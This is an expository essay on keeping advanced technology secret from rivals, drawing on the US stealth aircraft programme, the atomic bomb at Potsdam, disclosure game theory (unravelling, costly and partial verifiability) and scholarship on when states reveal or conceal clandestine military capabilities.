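# Keeping advanced technology secret from rivals: strategy, game theory and ethics

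## What can be kept secret, and from whom

Capability secrecy means keeping others from learning that one has a technology, how good it is, or how it works. Governments practise it with weapons, firms with manufacturing processes and unreleased products, and laboratories with results they think too valuable or dangerous to publish. Economists and international relations scholars have mostly studied when secrecy benefits those who keep it, while philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied when it is permissible.

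The United States kept its work on stealth aircraft secret for about three years. In the summer of 1977 the Defense Department concluded that it could build aircraft so hard to detect that no existing air defence could engage them. Perry (1980), the under secretary in charge of research, says in *Statement by William J. Perry* that the department then raised its investment roughly tenfold, started several high-priority programmes and classified "the very existence" of the work. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union went on building the radar-guided defences that the new aircraft would defeat. After the secret leaked to the press, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology on 22 August 1980. In the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), Brown says that the department would have preferred to stay silent for as long as it could, but that after the leaks a denial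 was neither appropriate nor credible.

Brown and the House subcommittee that criticized him disagreed about whether there was still a secret to keep, but neither doubted that keeping it had served the United States. *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the subcommittee called the announcement a serious mistake that damaged national security, and accused Brown of trying to make the administration look good in an election year. The effect of the concealment on everyone else is harder to judge, because the Pentagon hid different things from different groups.

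### Existence, strength, workings, danger

Secrecy can cover the fact that a capability exists, how strong it is, how it works, or what danger it poses. Brown disclosed that stealth existed and roughly how strong it was. Perry drew "a new security line" around the specific techniques, how well each worked, the vehicles' characteristics, the funding and the schedules. In November 1988 the Pentagon released a photograph of the stealth fighter, which had first flown in 1981, but still refused to discuss its cost, dimensions, speed or materials, according to the Associated Press's *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*.

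Whether a technology's existence is secret depends on how broadly one describes the technology, which the legal scholar Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls the problem of specification. During the Second World War, everyone expected the US government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one. The same problem arose at the 1980 press conference, when a reporter asked how the technology could have been so secret if the government had already alluded publicly to a bomber that would be harder to detect by radar. Brown answered that designers had always tried to make aircraft less visible to radar, and that the new idea was how far they could go. On that account, keeping the technology's existence secret meant hiding how much it could reduce an aircraft's visibility to radar.

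Merely knowing that a technology exists can also help an imitator a good deal. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or may spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. The idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, since a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Sometimes, the paper adds, even a demonstration that the thing is possible will help. How much it helps must depend on the technology. Perry stressed that stealth combined many techniques and did not rely on a single gimmick. If so, a rival who knew that stealth worked still had most of the labour to do.

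The hazards of making a product can stay hidden even when the product itself is publicized. Workers at Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, handled materials that reflect radar waves less readily than metal does. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OSHA Finds Safety Violations at Secret Lockheed Facility* that about 75 of them sued, blaming the materials for rashes, headaches, memory loss and cancer, and that some said they had been afraid to tell their doctors about their symptoms because the work was classified. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, alleged 88 wilful violations of the rule that employers must tell workers about dangerous materials, including unlabelled containers and safety data sheets without hazard warnings (Los Angeles Times, *$1.5-Million Fine Against Lockheed Urged by OSHA*). Lockheed eventually settled a suit covering 624 workers and denied wrongdoing.

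Here, the list of chemicals that a doctor needs also reveals part of how the aircraft is made. A Lockheed executive insisted that health and security did not conflict, since workers could show a doctor special data sheets that broke no security rule (Los Angeles Times, *Executive at Lockheed Rejects Danger Claims*). That is right in principle, because a data sheet can describe what a substance does to the skin without revealing what it does to radar, but the sheets have to be accurate.

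### The audiences

Pozen argues that a state has many secret-keepers and many targets, whereas much writing on secrecy assumes one of each. The holder of a dangerous technology has at least four audiences to consider: its rival, its allies, its own public and their representatives, and the people exposed to the danger.

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Churchill, an ally, knew beforehand that Truman would do this. Stalin, an ally fast becoming a rival, showed little interest because Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the bomb programme since autumn 1941, according to the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*. Two days later, Japan, the enemy, received a warning of "prompt and utter destruction"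 that did not mention the bomb. The American public and most of Congress knew nothing. The programme was therefore still secret from the citizens who paid for it after the coming rival had learned of it. In such a case, the usual argument for secrecy, that disclosure would help an adversary, holds only for information that the adversary's spies have missed or for other adversaries.

Pozen grades state secrets by depth. A secret is deep when outsiders do not even suspect it, and shallow when they know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. Depth falls as more people know, as more *kinds* of people know, as they know more, and as they learn it sooner. Pozen illustrates the second factor with a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers adds few people to the secret, but it may change the outcome, because their job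 is to enforce the law and the law forbids assassination. Timing matters for a similar reason. If the public learns of the plot the day after the killing, nobody outside the circle had a chance to influence it. In the case of stealth, the number of people mattered most. As annual funding grew perhaps a hundredfold, more people had to know, and leaks followed.

People endangered by a secret project often know about the project but not the danger. The Lockheed workers knew about the stealth fighter because they were building it, but said they did not know what it was doing to them. Former workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force site, sued to learn what the Air Force had burned in open pits there. The courts dismissed the case after the government declared everything about the site classified. Yet *Presidents and DoD Hide Behind Secrecy Shield at Area 51*, from the watchdog group POGO, notes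 that a 2005 emergency manual for the stealth fighter described the hazardous by-products of its burning wreckage, which is much the kind of information the workers had sought.

### Deception, ambiguity and privacy

Secrecy differs from deception in that it leaves someone without a true belief rather than giving them a false one. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher Mahon defines keeping a secret as not telling someone something you believe they don't know and believe is relevant to the exchange. Trying to make the listener believe something false is attempted deception, even if every word is true. A speaker can do this by being candid about everything except the important detail.

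Truman's remark to Stalin at Potsdam is hard to classify as secrecy or deception. No official record of it exists, but the State Department's *Editor's Note* collects recollections. Truman remembered casually mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". Secretary of State Byrnes remembered Truman saying that the bomb was far more destructive than any other known and that the United States would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Neither version contains anything false. If Truman hoped Stalin would picture a large conventional bomb, he was attempting to deceive him; if he merely wanted to say no more than an ally could demand, he was keeping a secret. Byrnes's version leans towards secrecy, since it told Stalin quite a lot. Stalin already knew about the bomb, and may have deceived Truman more successfully by seeming uncurious. In Mahon's view, one can keep a secret even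 from somebody who has already learned it without the keeper's knowledge, so Truman still kept one from Stalin, though it had no strategic effect.

Lying and keeping a secret differ morally, though philosophers dispute how much. Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Mahon replies that secrets need one too, because the keeper treats the other person as less deserving of the information than the keeper would want to be treated in the same position, though the justification can be weaker than for a lie.

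Strategic ambiguity is an open refusal to confirm or deny. When a reporter asked whether stealth reconnaissance aircraft had flown operationally, Brown declined to comment, which suggested that there might be something to hide. A flat denial would have been a lie, and Brown had ruled out lying. Ambiguity can also be useful in itself. Bostrom suggests that the Cold War superpowers may have kept their postures somewhat unclear because a threat to run a *risk* of war works only while the other side is unsure what will happen. But refusing to confirm what everybody already knows leaves hardly any ambiguity, as with the stealth fighter in the later 1980s, which aviation analysts discussed freely and the Defense Department would not acknowledge. Pozen calls such things open secrets, and they are secret only in that officials will not confirm them.

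Privacy protects a person from unwanted access to their body, attention or personal information. In a passage reproduced in Lee's *Bok*, Bok bases people's control over their secrets on four things: identity, plans, action and property. A company has plans and property, but it does not seem to have a sense of self to lose by opening its files. At the Burbank plant, a worker's diagnosis was private, while the contents of the drum were a trade secret. A company has a real property claim to its trade secrets, but other people's need for protection can outweigh it. *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets* (Dreyfuss, 2024) gives as examples the know-how for making crucial medical supplies and the algorithms and training data behind automated decisions that affect people's rights.

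### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Whether hiding a technology helps depends on what the other side will infer. In game theory, a player has private information when it knows something about itself, such as its strength, that others do not. According to Econlib, John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, modelled this by assuming that each player is one of several "types", each with its own preferences and its own estimate of how likely the other players are to be of each type.

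In an invented example, a country called North has either an aircraft that radar misses (the strong type) or only ordinary bombers (the weak type), and only North knows which. Its rival, South, puts the chance of a strong North at 30 per cent. South can spend 4 on new radars, which prevent a loss of 10 if North is strong and are useless otherwise. The radars are a countermeasure, a step a rival takes to reduce the value of a capability. They are worth building only if South thinks the chance of a strong North is above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent the expected saving is 3, less than the cost of 4, so South does not build them.

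Now a spy reports strange night flights. Suppose such a report reaches South 60 per cent of the time if North is strong and 20 per cent of the time if it is weak. Bayes' rule gives the revised belief:

P(strong | report) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

South builds. If no report had come, the same rule would have lowered the belief to about 18 per cent, because the absence of news is also evidence. When North itself chooses whether to speak, South can infer nearly everything from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

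North's behaviour can also reveal its strength. Suppose there is no spy, and North must decide in public whether to go on producing its ordinary bomber. A weak North needs the bomber. A strong North does not, and would save 3 by cancelling it, but loses 10 if South builds the radars. If only strong Norths cancelled, South would read a cancellation as proof of strength and build, so a strong North would lose 10 to save 3. It does better to copy the weak type. If both types keep the bomber, South learns nothing, its estimate stays at 30 per cent, and it does not build. This is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by acting differently and beliefs fit what each side observes. A strong North spends 3 on a bomber it doesn't need in order to keep the secret. South keeps the uncertain belief it started with and gains no false one, so even producing a bomber for show counts here as secrecy and not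 as deception.

The arrangement fails if South is more suspicious. If South starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that North is strong, it would build radars even while the bomber stays in production, and a strong North would stop paying for the disguise. In equilibrium, a strong North keeps the bomber two times in three. Seeing the bomber then lowers South's belief to exactly 40 per cent, and South builds radars seven times in ten.

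Although the numbers are made up, the inference is real. After President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, leaked stories linked his decision to stealth. Brown used the press conference to deny the link, saying that no stealth bomber was yet being designed.

### The risky period

The risky period runs from when a dangerous capability first exists until adequate defences or safeguards are in place. Most of the benefits of secrecy, and most of its harms to others, fall within this period. Secrecy slows imitators and keeps rivals from adapting, but it also keeps outsiders from working on a defence and people in danger from getting out of the way. Once protections are in place, a rival who learns of the capability can do little harm with that knowledge, and the people who were exposed are protected whether or not anyone told them of the danger. Some harms, such as lost trust, last longer.

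Secrecy can lower the yearly risk of a disaster but prolong the wait for safeguards. Suppose that with secrecy the risk is 1 per cent a year and safeguards take six years, for a total risk of about 5.9 per cent. Disclosure brings the safeguards in three years but helps imitators. If this raises the yearly risk to 3 per cent, the total is about 8.7 per cent and secrecy is safer. If the yearly risk rises only to 1.5 per cent, the total is about 4.4 per cent and disclosure is safer. Roughly speaking, halving the wait lowers the total risk as long as the yearly risk less than doubles.

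The sum applies only if everyone wants the period to end, which is often untrue of weapons. For the Soviet Union, an adequate defence against stealth meant radars that could find the aircraft, and the Pentagon wanted those to arrive as late as possible. Brown expected countermeasures, and then counters to those, with the attacker keeping the advantage throughout. The workers in Burbank were waiting for much simpler protection, accurate labels and a doctor they could talk to, and providing it would have helped the Soviet Union little.

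## Why silence gives information away, and when it does not

Anyone who keeps a technology secret during the risky period has to consider what a rival will infer from the silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently published the unravelling argument. In Milgrom's example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie or because the law forbids false advertising. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, because the receiver can check whatever the sender reveals. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

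### How unravelling works

Suppose North now wants to look strong to deter South. Its strength is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only North knows it. North can stage a free demonstration that shows exactly how strong it is. South treats North according to its best estimate of North's strength, so North wants that estimate to be as high as possible. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) uses the same numbers for a manager who is selling a firm.

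If no type of North ever demonstrated its strength, South would estimate that strength at 0.5, the average. Every type above 0.5 would then do better to demonstrate. South would infer that a silent North was below 0.5, and would lower its estimate to 0.25. Types between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by demonstrating too, which would lower the estimate for a silent North to 0.125. The estimate would keep halving until only a North with no strength at all had no reason to demonstrate.

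The players don't have to go through these rounds, because they can see where the reasoning leads. Suppose all types below some threshold T stay silent. South then estimates a silent North's strength at T/2. A North just below T could raise that estimate to almost T by demonstrating its strength, so it will not stay silent, and no threshold above zero can last. Smith proves this for any continuous spread of strengths in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. This holds because the average of all strengths below a threshold is always lower than the threshold.

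This works even if North is dishonest, as long as it can't fake a demonstration. The argument assumes that North knows its own strength and that South knows that it does. It also assumes that demonstrations are free, that every type wants to look stronger, and that South draws the right conclusion from silence. If any of these assumptions fails, secrecy may survive.

### When disclosure is costly

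A demonstration may help rivals to copy a technology or defend against it. Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost c to disclosure. North now discloses only if its strength minus the cost exceeds South's estimate of a silent North. At the threshold the two are equal:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If a demonstration costs 0.2, only types above 0.4 disclose. South estimates a silent North at 0.2, which is what a North at 0.4 would have left after paying for a demonstration. A North at 0.3 would have only 0.1 left, so it stays silent even though South then underestimates it. If the cost reaches 0.5, no type discloses.

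North would be better off if it could commit in advance to never disclosing, as Smith points out for firms. South's estimates are right on average, so demonstrations cannot raise the average estimate above 0.5, and each one has a cost. If that cost is 0.2, North discloses 60 per cent of the time and averages 0.38 instead of 0.5. But a North that turns out to be strong will want to break the commitment.

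Not every disclosure cost protects secrecy. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless some types would do worse by disclosing than by being taken for the weakest type. A fixed cost of 0.2 meets that condition, because a North with strength 0.1 would get a negative payoff from disclosing. But if the cost is 40 per cent of North's strength, perhaps because a better technology has more to copy, a North at the threshold T gets 0.6T by disclosing and T/2 by staying silent. It therefore discloses, and secrecy unravels as before.

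If a demonstration removes 60 per cent of North's strength, there are two equilibria. In one, South takes silence as a sign of zero strength, and every type of North discloses to avoid that. In the other, no type discloses, because South estimates a silent North's strength at 0.5 and even the strongest North would have only 0.4 left after a demonstration. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) likewise finds that outcomes in a broad class of disclosure games range from full revelation to none.

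The strongest types may stay silent if good news provokes a harmful response. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can take an action that hurts the disclosing firm, and is more likely to do so when the news is good. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling news.

### When there may be nothing to show

North may not know its own strength, perhaps because it has not run the test yet or the test gave no clear result. In Dye's 1985 model, the sender learns its strength only some of the time and cannot prove that it has learned nothing.

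Suppose that North is informed half the time and that disclosure is free again. A silent North may be uninformed, in which case its average strength is 0.5. Or it may be informed and below the threshold T, in which case its average strength is T/2. The uninformed make up half of all cases, and the informed types below the threshold make up another T/2. South's estimate of a silent North is therefore:

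(0.5 × 0.5 + T/2 × T/2) / (0.5 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

If North is exactly at the threshold T, it is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this estimate must equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

An informed North with strength below 0.41 can pass as uninformed because, as Jiang puts it, South gives silence some "benefit of doubt". The benefit shrinks as South becomes surer that North knows its own strength. If there is a 90% chance that North is informed, the threshold falls to about 0.24. A country that fires a missile in view of other countries' satellites and then refuses to discuss the result gets hardly any benefit of the doubt. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that uncertainty about how much evidence the sender has works in a similar way, provided that the sender cannot prove it has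 no more.

Silence can also persist because the receiver has only a few possible responses. Suppose South can either back down or stand firm, and backs down if it estimates North's strength at 0.4 or more. If North stays silent whatever its strength, South's estimate is 0.5 and it backs down. Even the strongest North then gains nothing by demonstrating its strength. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier studies in which discrete responses like these prevent full unravelling.

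North may also be unsure what South wants. If a demonstration might frighten South into either concessions or an arms programme, silence can be safer. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses this exception for companies that do not know their audience's preferences. A government with several audiences has a similar problem, since a demonstration that reassures an ally may alarm a rival.

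### When the aim is to look weak

A country planning a surprise wants its rival to think it weak, but it is usually much easier to prove that you have something than that you don't. North can prove that it has a stealth aircraft by flying it once in front of South's observers, but flying an ordinary bomber would not prove that it has no stealth aircraft. If weakness were as easy to prove as strength, the unravelling argument would run backwards. The weakest type would prove that it had nothing, the next weakest would prove that it had only a little, and South would infer that a silent North was the strongest type.

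Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, studied players who can make certifiable statements to one another before they play a game. They gave sufficient conditions for all private information to come out, along with examples where it does and does not. According to Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, if every type wants to pass for a stronger one, full disclosure requires that each type be able to prove it is *at least* as strong as it really is. The proof can leave open that the sender is stronger still, because a sceptical receiver will assume the weakest type that could have offered it. If every type wants to look weak, each must instead be able to prove that it is *no stronger* than it really is.

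Imagine three versions of North: one with no stealth aircraft, one with a crude design and one with an advanced design. The advanced North can prove what it has but doesn't want to. The crude North can fly its aircraft, which proves that it has at least a crude design but leaves South wondering whether it has something better. The North with no stealth aircraft can't prove anything. If South treated every silent North as advanced, it would often be wrong, because the weaker types are silent too. In equilibrium all three stay silent and South keeps its original estimate.

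This problem is called partial verifiability. Some types have no message that sets them apart from all the others. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that several papers find unravelling breaks down in such cases, but it also gives conditions under which full revelation returns if the sender acquires its information rather than starting with it. Even so, a player that wants to look weak can generally keep a secret more easily than one that wants to look strong, because its silence resembles that of players with nothing to show.

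Inspections can provide some evidence of absence. Suppose South thinks there is an even chance that North has stealth aircraft, and knows that North would have to keep them at one of ten airfields. South chooses five at random, searches them and finds nothing. The probability that North has the aircraft falls to:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

In the earlier example, South built new radars only if it put the chance of a strong North above 40 per cent. The search is therefore enough to stop South from building, even though half the airfields remain unsearched. If South would treat a refusal as an admission, a North that did have the aircraft would also let the inspectors in, because the search at least gives it an even chance of escaping detection.

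North may be unable to prove completely that it has no stealth aircraft. If South suspects that there is an eleventh airfield it doesn't know about, searching all ten will still leave some doubt. Iraq faced this difficulty over its weapons before the 2003 war. Each airfield that North opens may also expose other secrets, so even a country with no stealth aircraft may have reasons to refuse a search.

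### "Neither confirm nor deny"

If a government refuses to comment only when it has something to hide, its refusal is as good as a confirmation. Suppose South puts the chance that North has stealth reconnaissance aircraft at 30 per cent, and asks. North never lies, and always declines to comment if it has them. If it doesn't, it issues a denial four times in five and declines to comment the rest of the time. After a refusal, South's estimate rises to:

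0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

If North declines to comment every time, South's estimate stays at 30 per cent. The policy therefore works only to the extent that North also declines when it has nothing to hide. To keep South's estimate from rising above 40 per cent, North must decline to comment in at least 64 per cent of the cases where it could truthfully issue a denial.

Brown did not follow such a policy in 1980. He refused to comment on reconnaissance aircraft but issued a plain denial about the bomber, and the contrast gave listeners some reason to suspect that the reconnaissance aircraft existed.

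A government that consistently refuses to confirm or deny gives up truthful denials that might calm a rival who is about to spend money on countermeasures, or do something worse. When it has nothing to hide, it will be tempted to make an exception, but each exception makes its later refusals more revealing. A standing rule helps because officials can point to it and outsiders notice when they break it. The rule is most useful to a government whose denials people believe. If officials routinely lie, a rival will learn little from a denial or from the lack of one.

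### How people read silence

Most of these results depend on the receiver drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

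Instead, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. The senders' behaviour made sense given their beliefs about what receivers would guess, which were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. For example, a sender who has a 2 and expects silence to lead to a guess of 2.5 does better by saying nothing.

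It takes only a few trusting receivers to stop full unravelling. Go back to the case where demonstrations are free and North wants to look strong, and suppose that it cares about the average estimate among many observers. One in five thinks nothing of silence and estimates 0.5, while the rest draw the correct inference. The threshold then solves:

T = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × T/2, so T ≈ 0.17

If half the observers are trusting, the threshold rises to a third. The weakest types gain from this because observers, on average, overestimate their strength.

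Intelligence analysts are presumably more suspicious than people guessing numbers in a laboratory. But they may need years to learn what a rival was hiding, if they ever do, so they seldom get the repeated feedback that seems to matter in the experiment. Their suspicion could also lead them to the opposite mistake of assuming that every refusal to comment hides a weapon.

Company managers also depart from the theory when they volunteer bad news, which Smith notes they often do. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma in which voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often this happens. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Both motives are missing from the standard models, in which managers care only about the short-term share price.

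## Weapons that lose their value once they are known

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country comes under nuclear attack. A rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviets have told anyone about the machine. Dr Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that such a machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret, because it can't deter somebody who doesn't know it exists.

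In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Green and Long use the film to introduce a harder problem. The Soviets' machine in the film would have worked just as well after they announced it, but some real weapons can lose their value once a rival knows about them. If North finds a flaw that lets it disable South's missiles before launch, South can repair the flaw once it finds out. Green and Long call such weapons clandestine capabilities. North can't use the flaw to deter South while keeping it secret, and may not be able to exploit it once South knows.

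North could announce the capability without proving it, but it could make the same announcement if it had no such capability. In the film, an American general dismisses the Soviet ambassador's account of the machine as a trick. A demonstration would be more convincing, but South would also learn more from it about what to fix.

During the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *Invisible Stop Signs* (LaMonica, 2021) recounts that the captain believed he was under attack and meant to ready the weapon, until a senior officer on board talked him out of it. The Soviets probably loaded the torpedo to sink ships rather than deter them, so it was not quite a failed deterrent. Still, the Americans would presumably have been more careful if they had known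 about it. Moscow later built something closer to the machine in the film, a system called Perimetr for launching a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the leadership. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) reports that Moscow did not tell anyone about the system for some time.

Secrecy is not always to blame when a hidden weapon fails to deter. LaMonica also counts Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons as a failure, because Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973. But the attackers may well have suspected the weapons existed and judged that Israel would not use them in a limited war over territory it had captured six years earlier. If so, announcing them would have made little difference.

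### The price of revealing

Suppose a capability would be worth V to North in a war, the chance of war is p, and countermeasures would remove a share d of the wartime value once South knew. North should reveal the capability if the political gain G exceeds the expected loss:

G > p × d × V

If the capability is worth 100, the chance of war is 0.1 and countermeasures would remove 80 per cent of its value, North's expected loss from revealing it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. This is much smaller than the 80 that North would lose if war came, because the war will probably never happen.

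The political gain may come mostly from making war less likely. Suppose North would lose 300 in a war, minus whatever the capability is worth. If North keeps the secret, the capability is worth 100 and the chance of war is 10 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.1 × (300 − 100) = 20. If North reveals the capability, it is worth only 20, so the loss in a war would be 280. Revealing is therefore the better choice only if North believes it would cut the chance of war by nearly three-tenths, from 10 per cent to below 20/280, or about 7.1 per cent.

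North loses less by revealing the capability if the secret is likely to leak anyway. If there is an even chance that South would find out in time without being told, North's expected loss from revealing it is only 4, because half the time the secret would have got out regardless. Brown was in roughly this position in August 1980, when the press already had the story of stealth.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful in war. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will probably use it badly. In the 1860s, the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that it had little chance to work out how to use the weapon. Mahnken blames this for the gun's minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War. If lack of practice cuts the wartime value of North's hidden capability from 100 to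 70, while a revealed one would still be worth 20, the loss from revealing it drops from 8 to 5.

Secrecy can also keep information about weapons from a government's own planners. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the relevant programmes and have to trust that the secret weapons, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

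### Uniqueness and the rival's response

Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition. War is unlikely in any particular year, while the benefits of looking strong, such as reassured allies and a more cautious rival, can build up over decades.

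They predict a state's choice from how unique the capability is, meaning whether its owner has or could develop another way to do the same job, and how well the rival is likely to respond. In the example above, if there is only a one-in-four chance that South's bureaucracy will act on what it learns, North's expected loss from revealing falls from 8 to 2. If North also has a substitute that would make up half the loss, the expected loss falls to 1.

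Green and Long's 2017 article gives two extreme cases, one of a capability that would have been easy to counter once revealed and one of a capability that would have been hard to counter. East German intelligence sources alleged that in the early 1980s the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and the United States did not signal the capability to them. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air-defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

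The main test in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within reach of the United States. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how American microphones on the seabed picked them up and American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it feared the Soviets would build quieter submarines. They did so after a spy ring told them about the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover even some of its lost ability to follow them.

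From the 1970s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in protected waters near home, which analysts call bastions. In the 1980s the US Navy publicly announced a Maritime Strategy emphasizing its ability to hunt them there. By then it had more ways to find submarines, including ships towing long arrays of sensors and listening devices it could deploy quickly. The Soviets had already made the most obvious changes. Many Western civilian analysts doubted that the Navy could do what it said, but Soviet behaviour suggested that Moscow took the threat seriously.

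Green and Long conclude that the case confirms their predictions, and the move from concealment to signalling fits them. But the spy ring makes it harder to tell why the United States changed course. By the 1980s the Soviets already knew a good deal, so the United States had less to lose by revealing more, however unique the technology was. This is also a single case, chosen by Green and Long, who proposed the theory. Officials at the time had to guess how the Soviets would respond, which historians can now look up.

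In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of diffusion, the spread of a technology to others. Those who learn of a capability may copy it as well as block it. Green and Long replied in the same exchange. Part of the problem fits Green and Long's framework, because copying is one way a rival can respond. Copying by third parties fits less easily, since a state might correctly expect its main rival to do nothing and still regret what another government learned. If revealing North's capability creates a 20 per cent chance that a third country will copy it and do 30 worth of harm, the expected loss from revealing it rises from 8 to 14.

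### Showing what it does and hiding how

North may be able to reveal what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. Holmes argues that a navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping its missiles' technical details secret. LaMonica cites research by the risk analyst Vicki Bier and colleagues, who found that disclosing the overall scale of a defence but not the location of its gaps can deter better than full disclosure or complete secrecy. France's Maginot Line lacked this kind of secrecy, because the Germans knew in detail where it was and could go around it.

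The United States seems to have managed this with stealth in the 1980s, partly by deception. Green and Long report that French intelligence obtained a dossier showing what Western technology the KGB was trying to collect, and that the United States allegedly used it to feed the Soviets false information. This was meant to convince them that stealth worked while misleading them about how. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets had a better idea of the threats they would face, but it found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. A successful deception could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that stealth was hard to counter.

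Mahnken, a defence strategist and former Pentagon official, uses the term selective disclosure for revealing a capability to provoke a useful reaction. An ordinary weapons programme is public from the start, and a classified one hides the weapon to delay countermeasures. Selective disclosure may be intended to provoke them. If South spends 16 on defences against North's capability, and North values each unit South wastes at half a unit of its own, North gains 8, which offsets the full loss from revealing the capability in the original example. North could even show off a project it has abandoned as a technical dead end, hoping South will spend money pursuing it.

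Mahnken's case studies include two stealth aircraft that the Air Force revealed at very different stages. It hid the F-117 fighter for seven years but displayed the B-2 bomber in November 1988, before its first flight. The early display gave the Soviet Union more time to look for countermeasures, but also to worry about its huge, expensive air-defence network. Rivals may also suspect that a country that hid one aircraft for so long is hiding others, and Mahnken notes that such a reputation can make them more cautious.

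Mahnken proposes five questions for deciding whether to reveal a capability: how much the rival thinks it matters, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly the rival could counter it, how much effort that would take, and how soon the owner could take the next step. Answering them requires knowing the rival well, and Mahnken thinks the United States understands China and Russia less well than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. A government that reveals a weapon to provoke wasteful spending may instead prompt its rival to spend sensibly.

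In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, summarised American policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This policy is difficult to apply to weapons that could serve either purpose but not both.

### Revealing in a crisis

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a formal model of when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. Its report, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen et al., 2024), gives three reasons to reveal one.

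A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of moving forces or fighting. This works if the weaker side has underestimated the gap and will notice the new evidence. When the two sides are about equal, a state can reveal a weapon to make a reckless rival reconsider. Jensen and colleagues have in mind leaders who gamble because they think they are already losing, perhaps at home. A state can also reveal a weapon to compensate for performing poorly in another war. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the following years because Russian forces had done badly in Ukraine.

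The second reason looks the weakest. A leader who risks war to survive a power struggle at home may not care much about one more enemy weapon, and CSIS concedes that the tactic requires extensive intelligence about the rival's leadership. The problem with the Russian example is that Russia evidently had other reasons for such displays. Mahnken notes that President Putin unveiled a collection of new nuclear delivery systems in March 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The CSIS report also describes its model in words without giving the equations, so it is hard to tell how much the conclusions depend on particular assumptions.

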